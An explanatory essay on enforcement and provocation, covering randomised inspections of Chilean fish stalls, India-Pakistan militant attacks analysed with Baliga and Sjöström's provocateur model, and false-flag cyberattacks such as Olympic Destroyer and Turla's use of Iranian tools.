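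Geary and Gouk assume that each applicant gets one draw. If applicants could apply twice, with a new draw each time, someone who passes only A would have a 75 per cent chance of a loan, for an expected value of $150. The applicant in the deterrence row of the table would then pay $120 to pass A. The lender would have to limit repeat applications, just as the water-plant operator would have to limit attacks per draw.

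Applicants must also believe that the lender really chooses at random. Geary and Gouk suggest that this may require an auditor or a public source of random numbers. They also acknowledge the objection that two people with identical finances can get different decisions, which no audit can prevent. They reply that a single rule strict enough to deter gaming also rejects good applicants, often those least able to game it. That is a fair point about the total harm, but it may not satisfy an applicant who was rejected by chance.

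### Inspecting Chilean fish stalls

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but traders often sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial, run with the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, that tested different ways of enforcing the ban in September 2015. The trial covered 280 street markets in five regions, outside the city of Santiago. Groups of traders rotate among several markets during the week, and the researchers randomly assigned 106 such groups to different treatments.

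Inspectors visited 83 of the groups. They could confiscate illegal hake and fine the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. For 39 groups, they followed a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. For the other 44, the researchers picked the days at random each week without changing the number of visits. They also varied the frequency, so that 49 groups had one visit a week and 34 had several.

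The researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake at the stalls, so they could learn what traders did when no inspector was there. Most of the shoppers were women aged between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. They made about 900 visits and asked for hake even when none was on display. The table shows how much each kind of enforcement reduced the chance that a stall would sell them hake in any form.

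| Inspections | Change in the chance of finding hake |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points |
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points |
| Infrequent | −16.2 percentage points |
| Frequent | −7.0 percentage points |

These reductions are relative to groups without inspections, where the chance also fell, by 36 points, during the month.

The evidence for unpredictable visits is fairly good. If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 19.2 and 6.0 would arise by chance in about 4 per cent of such trials. The evidence on frequency is much weaker, because the gap between the frequency groups would arise by chance in about 28 per cent. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent inspections backfired, but the trial does not rule out that frequency made no difference.

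Unpredictable visits also took more resources. Sernapesca had to keep inspectors on call for longer, even though they made the same number of visits.

### How inspections taught evasion

The mystery shoppers found that some traders hid hake in a cooler behind their price board, while others put it on ice and said they had caught it legally in August. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine traders who told this story. Many traders admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

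This explains why a defender who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the inspections' success. Enforcement reduced the open sale of fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points but reduced sales of all kinds by only 13.0, and the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an inspection discourages sales by leading the trader to expect more inspections, but it also shows the trader where inspectors look and which excuses they accept. Suppose that a day's hake brings in $20 and the fine is $200. A trader who sells openly makes money on average if the chance of an inspection is below 10 per cent. Hiding the fish loses $2 in sales but, once the trader is good at it, avoids 70 per cent of fines. The expected fine is then $60 times the chance of an inspection, so selling is profitable on average if that chance is below 30 per cent.

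A trader who expects an inspection one day in five will stop selling hake at first, then start again after learning to hide it. Traders learn this faster when inspections are more frequent. In the model's simulations, frequent inspections work better in the early periods, worse in the middle ones, and better again at the end, when traders have little left to learn and respond mainly to the chance of a visit. Fewer inspections may work better for a one-month ban, which could end before that last stage, but they might not for a permanent ban.

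The economist Deniz Okat argued that an auditor should sometimes refrain from auditing even if audits cost nothing, because each one gives the other side a chance to study the auditor's method (described in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2019, an earlier version of *Slippery Fish*).

The trial randomised the timing of visits but not the decision threshold, so inspectors applied the same standard each time. That standard included an unwritten tolerance for supposedly frozen fish, in effect a small hidden threshold, and traders found it within weeks. Random timing made the next visit hard to predict but did not stop traders from exploiting this tolerance. To prevent that, Sernapesca would have had to vary what inspectors checked, for example by opening the coolers on some visits and testing frozen fish on others, or stop accepting the frozen-fish excuse.

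The researchers also tested a way to reduce illegal sales that did not rely on catching anyone. In some areas, Sernapesca sent letters and put up posters asking people not to eat hake in September. Where it ran this campaign without inspections, the chance of finding hake fell by 13.1 percentage points, about the same as with inspections alone. Lower demand makes illegal sales less profitable whether or not traders know the inspectors' schedule. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

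Neither the trial nor the lending studies included a provocateur. In a fish market, a provocateur might be a trader who slips hake into a rival's cooler. Random visits would make the trick less reliable, since the fish might spoil or the rival might find it before an inspector came. That protection would be lost if inspectors also acted on tip-offs, because the provocateur could then time the visit.

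### When to announce enforcement

Predictable visits are sometimes better than random ones, and the economist Edward Lazear worked out a rule for choosing between them in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Suppose ten police patrols can each watch one kilometre of a 100-kilometre road, and drivers gain 1 from each kilometre they speed. If the patrols hide, a driver who speeds has a 10 per cent chance of a fine on any kilometre. With a fine of 20, the expected loss is 2, which exceeds the gain, so nobody speeds. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow for only the ten watched kilometres.

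With a fine of 6, the expected loss from hidden patrols is only 0.6, so everyone speeds everywhere. The police do better to announce their positions, because drivers will then at least slow down for those ten kilometres. Lazear therefore advises hiding enforcement if the average risk is enough to deter people, and announcing it if the risk is too low.

The same reasoning applies to school tests. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know the questions, but those who find learning very hard may give up. A teacher can get more work out of the struggling pupils by saying what the test will cover.

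The police can do better still by announcing part of the plan. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), by the economists Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd, shows why a police force might pick some places or times arbitrarily and concentrate on them. With the fine at 6, the police could announce a crackdown on 50 kilometres of the road and hide all ten patrols within it. The chance of a fine there rises to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 1.2, so drivers slow down for 50 kilometres instead of ten. This works even if the drivers on that stretch are no worse than the others. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for the theory in Belgian police traffic data.

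A crackdown combines disclosure with randomness. Drivers need to know which part of the road it covers, or they will respond to the low average risk on the whole road, but the patrols' locations within that part must stay unknown to them so that they don't slow down only for the patrols.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model leads to similar advice for the fish markets, and suggests that the best policy may change as traders learn. Suppose Sernapesca can inspect each stall on 20 per cent of days. At first, traders stop selling hake if the chance of an inspection is above 10 per cent, so random visits to every market are enough. Once traders are good at hiding the hake, the chance has to exceed 30 per cent to deter them. The same number of visits would then deter nobody if Sernapesca spread them evenly, but could still deter traders in almost two-thirds of the markets if it announced which ones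 it would target.

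## Militant attacks and the risk of war between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Since their last war over the region, in 1999, most of their crises have begun with an attack by a militant group. A group that attacks India to make the two countries fight is a provocateur, and Pakistan bears India's response. But a group may also be working for Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI, in which case the attack is closer to encroachment by Pakistan through a proxy. A policy that deters a state sponsor may give a provocateur the fight it wants, and it is often hard to tell which of the two India is facing.

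### Three attacks and their sponsors

On 13 December 2001, five gunmen drove into the grounds of India's Parliament in Delhi and killed nine people before dying. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and said the ISI supported them. Pakistan condemned the attack and denied any part in it. In 2004 a former head of the ISI told Pakistan's Senate that Jaish-e-Mohammed had been involved. His statement is good evidence of the group's involvement, but it doesn't show whether the ISI ordered the attack.

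India sent several hundred thousand troops to the border. Pakistan did the same, partly by moving soldiers away from the Afghan border, where it had deployed them after the September 2001 attacks. The two armies faced each other for about ten months and then stood down.

More is known about the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, when ten gunmen arrived by sea and killed 166 people over three days. Indian police captured one of them, a Pakistani named Ajmal Kasab, and Pakistan conceded in February 2009 that the conspirators had planned part of the attack on its soil. David Headley, an American who scouted the targets for Lashkar-e-Taiba, testified in a US court that an ISI officer had given him money and instructions. Pakistan denies that the ISI was involved. Headley had a strong reason to help the prosecutors, because they had agreed not to seek the death penalty. His testimony also doesn't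 establish whether senior ISI officers knew about the plan.

India broke off peace talks and put diplomatic pressure on Pakistan, but did not use force. Baliga and Sjöström point out in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that Indian officials distinguished between the ISI and Pakistan's civilian government, which they thought had played no part. The two economists themselves treat ISI sponsorship of the attackers in both 2001 and 2008 as fact.

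On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. A group called The Resistance Front claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim. India says the group is a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba and that its intelligence services traced the attackers to Pakistan. Shrivastav's *Operation Sindoor Declassified* repeats this account. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral inquiry. The United States later listed The Resistance Front as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. The listing supports India's account of the group but not its claim about the Pakistani state.

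India suspended its treaty with Pakistan on sharing the Indus rivers. On the night of 6 May it struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, in an attack it named Operation Sindoor. Pakistan retaliated, and the fighting lasted nearly 88 hours, according to The Week's *Ajit Doval breaks silence on Operation Sindoor* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians. In a speech published by PMINDIA, his official website, Modi cited senior Pakistani officers' attendance at the dead militants' funerals as strong evidence of state sponsorship. The officers' attendance suggests sympathy, but they could have mourned the militants without having ordered the Pahalgam attack.

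| Attack | People killed | India's main response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2001 | 9 | Sent troops to the border for ten months |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | Diplomatic pressure |
| Uri army base, 2016 | 19 | Ground raids into Pakistani-held Kashmir |
| Pulwama police convoy, 2019 | 40 | Air strike inside Pakistan |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | Missile and drone strikes, four days of fighting |

India's response has clearly not depended on the number of deaths, since the deadliest attack drew the mildest response. Much of the change came from a new policy under Modi, who took office in 2014. *Modi@25* (Nanjappa, 2026), an article that favours the prime minister, describes it as a shift from "strategic restraint" to direct strikes across the border. By 2025, a militant group could reasonably expect that killing a few dozen Indians would lead India to attack Pakistan.

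### Treating terrorism as an act of war

On 10 May 2025, shortly before India and Pakistan announced an end to the fighting, unnamed senior officials said that India would treat any future act of terror on its soil as an "act of war" (The Week, *Any future terror act will be considered 'act of war' against India*, 2025). Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, said that India's strikes in 2016 and 2019 had already implied such a policy and that India had now made it explicit (quoted in Newslaundry, *New doctrine, old dangers*, 2025).

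India's policy is less definite than the phrase "act of war" suggests. Modi did not use the phrase when he addressed the country two days later. He promised a fitting reply to any terrorist attack, but "on our terms only". He also said that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail or distinguish between terrorists and a government that sponsors them.

It is also unclear which attacks count. The officials referred to any act of terror, but also to terrorists "linked to Pakistan". IISS's *India’s hardening policies towards terrorism and Pakistan* (2025) describes the policy as covering another Pakistan-based attack. India has therefore announced a very low threshold but kept the right to decide whether Pakistan was behind an attack and what response would be fitting.

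The argument for the policy is that it deters attacks. If the Pakistani army can restrain the militant groups, a threat against Pakistan gives the army a reason to do so. Treating the sponsor and the gunmen alike also makes the sponsor's denials less useful. India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, gave a similar rationale in August 2026, when he warned that nobody should mistake India's tolerance for weakness.

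The objection is that the policy gives any group that wants a war a way to provoke one. Suppose that, over ten years, Pakistan could prevent five attacks if it tried, and that a sixth would come from a group it does not control. Without the threat, all six happen, and each has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, so India should expect 0.6 wars. With the threat, Pakistan prevents four of the five, but each of the two remaining attacks has a 60 per cent chance of starting a war. India then suffers a third as many attacks but should expect 1.2 wars, twice as many. In this example, the threat reduces both attacks and wars only if the chance of war after each attack stays below 30 per cent.

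### The Delhi explosion and the year that followed

On 10 November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. India's cabinet called it a terrorist incident by "anti-national forces" but did not blame Pakistan. Investigators linked the suspects, several of them doctors from Kashmir, to Jaish-e-Mohammed. India did not attack Pakistan. The day after the explosion, a suicide bomber killed 12 people outside a court in Islamabad. Pakistan's prime minister blamed militants backed by India, and India denied the accusation.

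The Delhi attack came six months after India announced its red line, so the threat did not deter everyone. But the explosion did not start a war, so an attack is less likely to start one than the objection assumes. India's real threshold seems to be higher than the one it announced, and outsiders do not know where it is. This makes it harder for a provocateur to start a war, but it also weakens the threat to a state sponsor, which has now seen India not respond militarily to an attack in its capital.

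Indian officials have kept repeating the threat. In October 2026, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh promised an even stronger response to any future attack from Pakistan, according to The New Indian Express' *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response* (2026). He also warned of lone attackers, citing a co-pilot accused of trying to crash a FlyDubai passenger plane. A threat against Pakistan cannot deter an attacker who has no sponsor there. Two weeks later, Singh again called the red line non-negotiable, Hindustan Times' *Op Sindoor drew non-negotiable red line on terrorism* (2026) reports.

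Some Indian commentators doubt that the threat is working. *India needs a new deterrence doctrine* (2026), a September opinion article in the Hindustan Times, praises Operation Sindoor for its brevity but concludes that Islamabad is apparently willing to risk another such operation. According to Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026), India has meanwhile narrowed the scope for talks, which leaves the two governments fewer ways to calm a crisis.

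India had not launched a second operation by the autumn of 2026, but this is very weak evidence that the red line deters attacks. The five crises in the table came about six years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of eighteen months passing without another crisis would be roughly 77 per cent even if the red line deterred nobody.

### A game in which each side fears the other

Baliga and Sjöström's model, published in 2012, explains how a provocateur can push two countries towards war even if both know exactly what the provocateur wants. It starts with two leaders who simultaneously choose either a dovish action or a hawkish one, such as moving troops to the border or launching a strike. Each leader receives the following payoff.

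| | Other side is hawkish | Other side is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| Dovish | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the other leader does not know. The advantage of being aggressive towards a peaceful opponent is *μ*, and *d* is the harm from being peaceful when the opponent is aggressive. If the other side is hawkish with probability *p*, a leader gains by being hawkish when

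*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* > 0.

If *d* is larger than *μ*, the gain rises with *p*, so each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If *μ* is larger than *d*, the actions are strategic substitutes, and a leader who expects aggression is more likely to back down. Baliga and Sjöström associate strategic complements with the spiral of fear before the First World War, and strategic substitutes with the failure to deter Hitler before the Second World War.

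Suppose that *μ* is 10 and *d* is 85, and that each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 95. A leader with a cost below 10 is hawkish and one with a cost above 85 is dovish, whatever the other side does. The rest are moderates, who want to match the other side.

Both leaders follow a cutoff strategy, which means being hawkish if their cost is at or below some level *x*. The other side is then hawkish with probability *x*/95, and a leader whose cost is exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two actions. This gives

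*x* = 10 + 75 × *x*/95,

so *x* is 47.5. Each side is hawkish half the time, although only about one leader in ten would be hawkish regardless. Fear accounts for the rest. A leader with a cost just above 10 is hawkish because the opponent might have a cost below 10, which gives leaders with slightly higher costs a reason to be hawkish too, and so on up to 47.5.

### How a known provocateur moves both sides

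The model then adds a provocateur in Pakistan that knows the Pakistani leader's cost, perhaps because it has contacts in the government. It wants Pakistan to be hawkish and India to be dovish, and everybody knows this. Before the leaders choose, the provocateur can send a public message. In the basic model the message does no damage, but an attack that harms all three parties works the same way, provided the harm to the provocateur is not too great.

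The provocateur has no reason to provoke India if Pakistan's leader will be hawkish anyway or dovish regardless. In both cases, a provocation would only make India more aggressive. A provocation is useful only if the leader is a moderate who would stay peaceful without one but turn hawkish after one for fear of India's reaction.

India understands this, so it treats a provocation as a sign that Pakistan's leader is about to become hawkish. India then responds unless its own cost is above 85, so it responds about 89 per cent of the time. Pakistan's leader expects this and is hawkish if their own cost is no more than 10 + 75 × 0.895, or about 77. Each side correctly predicts what the other will do, but both would have had less reason to be aggressive without the provocation.

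India can know that Pakistan's leader had no part in the attack and still expect that leader to turn hawkish. Better attribution would therefore not remove this danger, although blaming the wrong party creates another one. "They want to suck you into a bigger fight," Baliga says of provocateurs in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012).

Provocation fails if the actions are strategic substitutes, because a message that makes India more hawkish then makes Pakistan's leader more likely to back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants. In that case, a pacifist in Pakistan can influence events by holding a peace rally, which shows India that Pakistan will give way. India becomes more hawkish, and Pakistan's leader backs down. Pakistan's leader would rather ban such rallies because they benefit India and harm Pakistan.

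It is uncertain which case describes India and Pakistan. The troop movements of 2001 and the exchange of strikes in May 2025 seem to fit the case of complements, in which aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive. Studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, but Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly reduced it. The model still works if there is a small chance that India would back down when threatened, but not if that chance is large.

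### Why silence also raises tension

If the provocateur does not act, India should think it more likely that Pakistan's leader is hawkish. In the example, suppose at first that the leader would be hawkish at costs up to 47.5 if no provocation occurred. The provocateur acts when the leader's cost is between 47.5 and 77, so if it does not act, the cost must be either below 47.5, making the leader hawkish, or above 77, making the leader dovish. There are many more possible costs in the first range, so India should raise its estimate of the chance of a hawkish Pakistan from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent.

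India then becomes more hawkish, which makes Pakistan's leader more hawkish. This continues until, if the provocateur stays silent, Pakistan's leader is hawkish at costs up to about 64 and India at costs up to about 69. At that point, the provocateur acts only when the Pakistani leader's cost is between 64 and 77.

| | Without a provocateur | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Pakistan is hawkish | 50% | 81% |
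| Chance that India is hawkish | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that both are peaceful | 25% | 5% |

The provocateur sends a provocation less than 15 per cent of the time, but the provocateur's presence reduces the chance of peace from one in four to about one in twenty.

Leaders of every kind would do better without the provocateur, including those who share its aims. A Pakistani leader with a cost of 5 is always hawkish and would break even on average without the provocateur. With it, that leader loses about 2, because India is less likely to be caught off guard. A leader with a cost of 70 would lose 42.5 on average by staying peaceful without the provocateur, but loses about 69 after a provocation. A leader with a cost of 90 is always peaceful, and the provocateur's presence raises its average loss from 42.5 to about 61.

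A second provocateur in India could raise or lower the chance of peace, because Pakistan would learn something about India's leader from whether that provocateur acted. With the numbers in this example, the chance would fall a little further, from about 5 to 4 per cent.

Silence also has a weaker effect if the provocateur might not know what Pakistan's leader would do. An uninformed provocateur has to gamble, and the gamble is better when tension is already high. When tension is low, an attack may make India hawkish while Pakistan stays peaceful, which is the provocateur's worst outcome.

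Baliga and Sjöström conclude that an ISI-backed provocation is moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, since the ISI would not bother to provoke India if those leaders were already hawks. A lack of provocation is therefore bad news, and Baliga's example is that there was no terrorist activity before Pakistan's army attacked at Kargil in 1999. That claim is too strong. Militants were killing people in Kashmir throughout the late 1990s, so India could hardly have taken a lack of attacks as a warning. The model's sharp distinction between provocation and silence is hard to apply where smaller attacks are common.

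### Refusing to respond

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism can always be defeated because it works only if the target reacts as the terrorists wish. "You can always refuse to do what they want you to do," he wrote, in a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote.

In the example, neither side gains by holding back alone after a provocation. India expects Pakistan to be hawkish, so an Indian leader with a cost of 60 loses 60 by responding and 85 by holding back. A Pakistani leader with a cost of 70 loses about 69 by being hawkish and 76 by staying peaceful. If both held back, neither would lose anything.

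The model also has an outcome in which everyone ignores the provocateur from the start, and the chance of peace is then 25 per cent again. But once the two sides expect provocations to work, it is hard to switch to that outcome. Each leader wants the other to be peaceful, whatever their own plans, so neither can learn the other's intentions from a call for mutual restraint. A leader who suggests restraint might be a hawk trying to catch the other off guard.

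Domestic politics can make restraint harder still. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 US election partly because voters thought he had handled the Iran hostage crisis badly. Suppose an Indian leader gains 5 in popularity by responding to a provocation. India then responds at costs up to 90 instead of 85, Pakistan's leader turns hawkish at costs up to 81 instead of 77, and the chance that both stay peaceful falls from about 5 to 3.5 per cent. If the gain in popularity is large enough, the outcome in which everyone ignores the provocateur disappears. A prime minister who has announced a red line probably gains more by responding, and loses more by holding back, than one who has said nothing.

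India's own record fits Fromkin's argument better. India held back after the Mumbai attacks and the Delhi explosion, and Pakistan's army did not take advantage either time. Restraint may be safer than the model suggests when the other side has little to gain by attacking first. But restraint left much of Lashkar-e-Taiba's organisation intact, and supporters of the newer policy can point out that some of the same people may have gone on to plan further attacks.

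### Making the response less certain

India might also reduce the incentive to provoke it by making its response less predictable. In the example, a Pakistani leader with a cost of 70 turns hawkish only if the chance of an Indian response is above 80 per cent. Suppose India could commit to responding to a random half of all provocations. Pakistan's leader would then be hawkish only at costs up to 47.5, the same limit as without a provocateur, so an attack could no longer make a peaceful leader hawkish.

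Randomising would also halve the punishment that a state sponsor expects. India would have to double the damage of each response to make up for this, which would make the wars that did happen much worse. As with a die roll over Berlin, India's leaders also might not act on the result.

In practice, India decides after each attack whether Pakistan was responsible and how to respond, which creates some uncertainty without a formal random draw. But this uncertainty helps against a provocateur only if Pakistan's leaders also think a strike is fairly unlikely. If Pakistan's army prepares for the worst, the provocateur's uncertainty about India's response does not prevent the spiral.

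### The model in a laboratory

In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) tested the model with 200 people at a university in Mexico City. The payoffs were equivalent to those in the example, with 95 points added to every outcome. Two peaceful players got 95 points each, while a peaceful player facing a hawkish one got 10. The instructions called the actions A and B, so the players weren't thinking about war when they chose.

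Some groups played in pairs. Others had a third player who saw the first player's cost and then publicly announced A or B. In one treatment, this third player was a provocateur, who earned more if the first player was hawkish and the second dovish. In the other, it was a peacemaker, who earned more if both were dovish. Everyone knew what the third player wanted. Each group played twelve paid rounds with changing partners and roles, then switched to a different version of the game.

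The model predicts that provocateurs will send hawkish messages less than 15 per cent of the time, and only when the first player is a suitable moderate. In the experiment, they sent them about half the time, with no clear relation to the first player's cost. The messages therefore gave the other players no useful information, but the players responded to them anyway. These are the shares of hawkish choices in the first half of the experiment, adjusted for the players' costs.

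| Third player | Message | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% |
| Provocateur | Hawkish | 46% |
| Provocateur | Dovish | 23% |
| Peacemaker | Hawkish | 57% |
| Peacemaker | Dovish | 15% |

The figure of 57 per cent rests on only 15 hawkish messages from peacemakers, which were probably mistakes.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain the results with Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. About 79 per cent of players were moderates who wanted to match their opponent. If a moderate thinks the opponent will follow the announcement, the moderate does best to follow it too, even though it contains no information and comes from someone with an obvious bias.

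This makes provocation easier than in the model, because the provocateur doesn't need inside knowledge of a leader's intentions. An attack can work just by making both governments expect a fight. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that a provocateur's presence raises tension even when the provocateur is silent. Players were hawkish 34 per cent of the time with a provocateur and 36 per cent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates were similar because the calming effect of dovish messages offset the effect of hawkish ones.

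Peacemakers were more effective than the theory predicts. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that "dovish extremist action cannot work" in this kind of conflict, but a peacemaker's presence cut hawkish choices to about 19 per cent. The effect may not last, because people who had already played the game in pairs made hawkish choices about 30 per cent of the time after either message from a peacemaker. These experienced players still responded to a provocateur's messages, making hawkish choices 49 per cent of the time after a hawkish message and 37 per cent after a dovish one.

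A public call for calm after an attack might therefore help, especially if each government expects the other to heed it. The experiment cannot show how much, because the provocateurs in Mexico City only announced a letter. Militants, by contrast, kill people, which angers the public and gives leaders reasons to retaliate that don't depend on what they expect the other side to do.

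## False flags in cyberattacks and the problem of blaming the right party

Investigators of a cyberattack have mostly code, network addresses and server logs, any of which the attacker may have altered. After a bombing, by contrast, they may have a captured gunman or a witness. In a false flag operation, the attacker arranges for the evidence to point to someone else.

### A North Korean fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

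On 9 February 2018, malicious software disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. The attackers had used North Korean network addresses, and the code that erased files resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea.

Cisco Talos warned at the time that similar code is weak evidence, because hackers reuse one another's work and sometimes copy it to mislead investigators. But Olympic Destroyer's file eraser also contained a more distinctive clue. Most programs built with Microsoft's standard tools carry a "Rich header", an undocumented list of the tools used and the number of components in the program. The eraser's header was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

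Kaspersky's analysts exposed the fake by comparing the header with the program's code, according to the company's research blog, Securelist. The header indicated that the eraser was built with Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s. But the eraser referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolset came out, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version of Visual Studio. Building the same code with the 2010 tools produces a completely different header, so the attackers must have copied theirs from the Lazarus file.

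Someone in France uploaded another copy of the eraser to a virus-scanning service that day, and its header was genuine. According to its time stamp, the attackers built this copy less than two hours after they hit hotels in Pyeongchang. They had also removed an hour-long delay before the computers shut down. The analysts concluded that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

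Kaspersky had noticed the match on 13 February, but it seemed "too good to be true" and the company held back from blaming anyone. Showing that the header was fake removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real culprit. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers had used some of the same internet services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but called the question of who was responsible open.

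In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this and other attacks, but the charges have not led to convictions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) links the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The indictment also alleges that the hackers wrote the code to look like Lazarus's work, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

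### Russian hackers on Iranian servers

Turla, a hacking group that Western officials suspect is based in Russia, took over another group's real tools rather than just imitating them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2017 and 2018 that Turla was using two spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus. After studying more victims, it concluded that the programs were very likely Iranian. *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) sets out the evidence, which the NCSC gathered with the US National Security Agency.

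Someone using an address linked to Iranian hackers had installed the program on some victims' computers, and Turla's servers connected to it later. Turla needed the Iranians' encryption keys to connect. It had broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied files, passwords and a record of what the group's operators typed.

A log file from one victim is evidence that the two groups were not working together. Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian back door and marked likely finds "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!", whereas a partner could have asked the Iranians for a list. The NCSC concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing. The Express Tribune notes that Russia and Iran have both repeatedly denied Western hacking allegations.

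The investigation took two years, according to Computer Weekly. Until the agencies published their findings, a victim in the Middle East who found one of these programs had good reason to blame Iran.

### Hiding behind a suspect or starting a fight

According to Silicon UK's *Russian Cyber-Spies ‘Hijacked Iranian Attack Infrastructure’*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that Turla had not been trying to frame anyone and called the operation opportunistic. Turla was stealing documents and would have preferred to go unnoticed. The Iranian tools gave it access, as well as cover if the theft was detected. It was an encroacher trying to avoid a response, and any retaliation against Iran would have been a by-product.

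A provocateur, by contrast, needs the victim to notice the attack and blame someone else. One way to tell provocation from cover is to ask what the attacker would have gained if nobody had blamed the innocent party. Turla would still have had the documents, and whoever attacked the Olympics would still have disrupted the ceremony, so cover is the likelier motive in both cases.

A false flag meant only to hide the attacker can still start a conflict. North Korea had sent athletes and a senior delegation to the Pyeongchang Olympics during a rare thaw with the South. If Seoul had believed the planted evidence against the North and retaliated, it could have ended the thaw, whether or not the attackers wanted that.

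The two motives also call for different amounts of deception. An attacker who wants cover only has to leave the defender too unsure to act, so a fake that investigators half believe may be enough, but a provocateur has to make the defender sure enough to act against the chosen party.

### Warships that never left port

Early on 19 June 2021, a public ship-tracking site showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen approaching Sevastopol, a naval port in Russian-occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 kilometres away. The false tracks came within two nautical miles of the Russian base, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*.

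Ships avoid collisions by broadcasting their positions over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking sites collect these signals from receivers around the world. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the analyst Bjorn Bergman reports suspicious tracks for nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. The tracks shared a technical pattern, and only receivers on land, not satellites, had reported them. Bergman compared the tracks of 15 ships with satellite images taken at the same moment and found no ship at any of the reported positions. The confirmed and suspected fakes put 11 warships from NATO and allied countries inside Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea.

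Nobody has established who made the tracks or why. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* says such fakery is usually associated with Russian electronic warfare. It suggests the motive for the Sevastopol track may have been mischief, or a wish to build evidence of hostile intent before HMS Defender's real voyage past Crimea on 23 June. On that voyage the ship did enter the disputed waters, and Russia said it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path.

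Other explanations are possible. The Maritime Executive's *Who Moved the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, about a similar case in the Black Sea, says Russia was capable of the fakery, but the crews could also have programmed their own equipment to send false positions. Bergman also found suspected false tracks that put Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters, which is odd if the aim was to make NATO look aggressive. Someone may have been testing whether they could produce believable tracks.

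The purpose of the fake tracks depends on who made them. If Russia did, its commanders would have known they were false, and the likely purpose would be to create a public pretext for something Russia already wanted to do. If a third party made them to alarm Russia, they were staged signals. The tracks themselves did no damage and nobody attacked the ships because of them, so there is less evidence of motive than in Turla's case.

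### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two states. The name comes from the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and remains unchanged. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, though none ever did. The militant group in Baliga and Sjöström's model of India and Pakistan is a provocateur of this kind.

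*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that technology has made it more plausible for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between other states, an idea many experts had considered unworkable. A terrorist group would find it very hard to get a nuclear weapon, but it might be able to corrupt the information that nuclear-armed governments rely on. AI makes forgeries easier to produce, and the volume of data reaching officials makes each item harder to check. In a crisis, people also tend to judge quickly and believe what they already expect.

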